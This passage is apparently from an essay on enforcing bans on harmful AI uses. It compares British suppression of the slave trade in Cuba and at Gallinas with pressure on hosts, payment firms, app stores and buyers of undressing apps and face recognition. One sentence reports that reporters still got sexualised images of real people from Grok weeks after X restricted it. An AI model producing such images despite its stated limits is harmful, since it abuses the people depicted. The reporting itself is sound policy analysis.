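Dealers in Cuba also sold captives more or less openly for years. In 1836, more than 15 years after Spain's treaty with Britain took effect, a Havana newspaper carried an advertisement for newly imported Africans. Martinez reports that a new governor closed Havana's open markets for such captives in the early 1840s. In 1845 Spain passed a stricter penal law, and imports fell sharply. British officials in Havana believed that enforcement had raised prices so much that the trade was no longer profitable.

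The improvement did not last, because sugar prices rose in the 1850s, planters were willing to pay more for captives, and the authorities relaxed enforcement. The 1845 law also had a large gap. It barred officials from disturbing an owner's possession of slaves on the pretext of where they had come from, so a dealer only had to get captives from the beach to a plantation to put them out of officials' reach.

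British estimates put arrivals at about 30,000 in 1859 and 24,000 in 1861. They then fell to about 11,000 in 1862, 7,500 in 1863, 6,800 in 1864 and fewer than 200 in 1865. The search treaty of 1862 probably started the decline, and Martinez thinks the Cuban authorities then began to see the end of the trade as inevitable. Doubts about the future of slavery also contributed to it.

Cuba shows that closing a market works only while the local government enforces the ban. Officials in Havana had the same laws and police in the 1840s as they did a few years later, when they let the trade revive.

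### Burning the slave depots at Gallinas

Britain also tried to stop the trade at its source. Traders on the African coast kept captives in depots called barracoons until a ship arrived. In 1840 Captain Joseph Denman went ashore at Gallinas, near Sierra Leone, to rescue a free African woman and her infant, both British subjects, who had been kidnapped. Years earlier he had commanded the prize crew that took the *Maria da Gloria* back across the Atlantic, and the experience made him a committed abolitionist.

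After rescuing them, Denman persuaded the local chief to sign a treaty banning the slave trade. The chief's men then helped him burn the Spanish traders' storehouses and free their captives. Two other British captains soon did the same elsewhere on the coast. The Admiralty promoted Denman, Parliament gave him and his men £4,000, and Palmerston told other officers to copy him.

A depot was a good target because it could not sail away and held the captives, usually the largest part of the trader's investment. Unlike a trader who lost an empty ship, one who lost his depot had to start again. According to Martinez, the trade in that area fell steeply, and slave dealers in Cuba considered the new tactic a serious threat. Much of the evidence for this comes from Denman's own testimony to Parliament, and others, including Commodore Charles Hotham, were sceptical of his strategy.

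A change of minister and a legal opinion undid the policy within a few years. Lord Aberdeen, who replaced Palmerston as foreign secretary in 1841, circulated a letter saying that the government's lawyers thought such raids broke international law. Slave traders soon heard about the letter and resumed business, while new officers went back to patrolling at a distance. One of the Spanish traders sued Denman in England for £180,000.

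The court ruled for Denman only in 1848. A new legal opinion then held that officers could destroy depots if a treaty with the local chief authorised it, as Denman's had. The navy signed more treaties with chiefs and resumed the raids, but it had lost several years. Parliament had been more careful in 1839, when it passed a law protecting officers from lawsuits over the Portuguese ships they seized. An AI regulator should settle its legal powers before it closes a supplier's business, since a firm with good lawyers can keep an uncertain case going for years.

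### Why a market exposes a hidden act

The slave trade was easiest to police at the point of sale. A captain could hide his ship at sea because buyers didn't need to find it there. But to sell 400 people, he had to bring them ashore and contact buyers. If buyers could find him, the police could too, when they wanted to.

Anyone who commits a hidden act for money and wants strangers as customers has to tell them what he sells and how to pay for it, so an investigator can pose as a customer. The seller can lower this risk by dealing only with people he knows, but then he usually has fewer customers.

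Finding a seller is not enough if he can reopen cheaply. Suppose a business makes a profit of m a day while it is open, and each closure forces it to spend S on reopening. Reopening pays only if it then stays open for more than

S / m days

The firm in the earlier example, which sells sexual images of real people, made 1.2 million euros a year before any fine, or about 3,300 euros a day. If a new domain name and new advertising cost it 40,000 euros (an invented figure), it recovers the money in 12 days, so it stays profitable even if a regulator closes each new site after a month. If advertising platforms and card companies also refuse its business, and this halves its daily profit and doubles the cost of reopening, it needs about seven weeks to recover the money. The same regulator can then make it unprofitable by closing each site before it recovers its costs.

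Enforcing against a seller's buyers and suppliers therefore reduces the seller's earnings and makes it more expensive to start again. A slave trader who lost a voyage had to pay for a whole new one. Few AI sellers face a comparable expense, so enforcers have to act faster than Brazil's did.

### Where a banned AI use meets a market

Six kinds of business or customer commonly come into contact with a banned AI use:

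| Point of contact | What it can refuse to do | How a violator can respond |
|---|---|---|
| Model host | Distribute a model tuned for the banned use | Upload it again under another name or on another site |
| Cloud seller | Rent out chips | Open an account elsewhere |
| App store | List the app | Call it a photo editor, or move to a website |
| Payment firm | Process cards | Take cryptocurrency, or bill through a shell company |
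| Advertising platform or search engine | Show advertisements or links | Open new advertiser accounts and change domain names |
| Buyer of the output | Pay for the results or act on them | Conceal where the results came from |

These firms are often easier to influence than the violator. A card company or an app store earns very little from one undressing app and has a lot to lose from a fine or a scandal. But an intermediary that profits heavily from a banned use will be reluctant to enforce the ban. Brazilian estate owners were intermediaries in the slave trade, since the captives came ashore on their beaches, and they helped the traders because they wanted to buy captives.

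Private companies can also refuse lawful customers by mistake or out of excessive caution. A payment firm has little reason to distinguish lawful adult sites from unlawful ones when it can drop both. A legal duty to act should therefore come with a clear description of what the law bans and a quick way to appeal.

### What happened to tools for sexual images

Undressing sites depend on a few large companies. In July 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, examined 85 of them, which together averaged 18.5 million visitors a month. Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery to 62 of the sites, and 54 used Google's sign-in system. Indicator estimated that the sites might earn up to $36 million a year, though such estimates are rough. Three companies could therefore have disrupted most of these sites, at least until the owners found replacements.

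Advertising seems to be a particularly strong point of control. Alexios Mantzarlis, who later tested the undressing sites for the EU's ban, counted more than 8,000 advertisements for an app called Crush AI on Meta's platforms in the first two weeks of 2025. About 90% of the traffic to the app's websites came from Facebook and Instagram. But removing individual advertisements did not stop the seller, which set up dozens of advertiser accounts and kept changing its domain names. In June 2025 Meta sued the company behind the app. Since March, Meta had also shared more than 3,800 web addresses of such services with other technology companies, which makes it harder for a seller to move from one platform to another.

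App stores removed only some of the apps that outsiders reported. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, identified 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's App Store that could undress people in photographs. Google suspended 31 (56%) and Apple removed 28 (60%). Apple later restored two after their developers submitted new versions. The apps had 705 million downloads in total, but this greatly overstates the abuse, because many were general image tools that most customers presumably used for other purposes.

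The clearest case of reappearance involves model files. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, hosted many that could imitate particular real people. Under pressure from payment companies, it banned these models in May 2025, but its card processor still stopped serving it that month. Users had saved copies, and by July they had uploaded more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, a much larger host, as 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* (2025). The ban probably made the models harder for casual users to find, but they stayed in circulation, as they will whenever one host bans files that another accepts.

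Legal action has closed some sites too. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 undressing sites, which had received 200 million visits in six months. By the middle of 2025, ten of the sites had gone offline or blocked visitors from California. That count overstates the lawsuit's effect, because a site that only blocks Californians can keep selling to everyone else.

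Despite all this, nearly all of the largest sites were still online when the EU's ban took effect, so counts of removed apps and advertisements can be misleading. Total visits to such services would be a better measure, and the number of people who find sexual images of themselves would be better still, but nobody publishes reliable figures for either over time.

### Penalising the buyer

A regulator can sometimes reach the buyer when it cannot reach the seller. Clearview AI, an American company, built a face recognition database by collecting billions of photographs from the internet. Data protection authorities in Italy, Greece and France each fined it 20 million euros in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it 30.5 million in 2024. Clearview has no offices in the EU and called the Dutch decision unenforceable.

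In 2021 Sweden's data protection authority instead fined a customer, the Swedish police, 2.5 million kronor (about 250,000 euros) because officers had used Clearview unlawfully. This was a small fraction of the other fines, but the police could hardly ignore it or move abroad. The Dutch authority also warned that organisations in the Netherlands could face heavy fines for using the service. Together, such measures can close a market to a seller even if the seller never pays a fine.

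The same approach would suit emotion recognition at work, because an employer in Europe is much easier to find than a software company in another country. It also suits social scoring, since the scores are useless unless a landlord, lender or public office acts on them. It suits undressing apps much less well, because they have millions of customers. A state could prosecute some of those customers, but it would face the problem that Brazil avoided by not prosecuting its planters.

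### Withdrawing a model through its supplier

The quickest way to stop people from using a model is to order its developer to switch it off, provided that nobody else has the weights. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an analysis in Lawfare. Anthropic restored them on 1 July.

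The order is good evidence of how much control a supplier has, although it did not concern the kind of banned use on the EU's list. The government dealt with one company, and every customer lost access, wherever they lived, which is more complete coverage than any naval patrol ever had. The government did not need to find any users or inspect their computers.

It was also indiscriminate, because a company using the models to check its software lost them along with anyone using them to cause harm. Making the developer block particular requests or close particular accounts would be a more proportionate way to enforce an ordinary ban on a use. X tried something like this in January 2026, when it restricted how its assistant Grok could edit pictures of real people. Reporters could still get sexualised images out of it weeks later, so outsiders need to test a supplier's promises.

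The legal basis of the American system is unclear. An executive order in the same month described a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government early access to new models. The order stated explicitly that it did not create a licensing requirement, but Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice. By early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. A power based on unpublished arrangements is easy to misuse, and a later official could reverse it as quickly as Aberdeen reversed Palmerston's policy at Gallinas.

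An order like this also works only if the developer has kept the model's weights private. A company that had published its weights could have stopped its hosted service, but not the copies people had already downloaded.

### Uses that sell nothing

Enforcement through markets does not reach organisations that operate outside them. An organisation that runs a banned model on its own chips for its own purposes has no customers, advertisements or card payments. Authorities can use the vendor to reach an employer that buys emotion-recognition software, but an employer that builds its own from open-weight models has no vendor. In both cases, authorities are more likely to succeed by turning to employees and office records than by relying on platforms.

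The man who makes pictures of his neighbour deals with a supplier only once, when he downloads a model. If he chooses a file tuned for sexual images of real people, the host can refuse to distribute it, which may stop somebody who lacks the skill or patience to look elsewhere. If he downloads a general image model, his request looks like thousands of others the host receives that day. He can then tune the model at home with photographs from her social media page. He buys nothing more and sells nothing, so if he keeps the pictures to himself, no app store, bank or advertising company has a chance to refuse him service.
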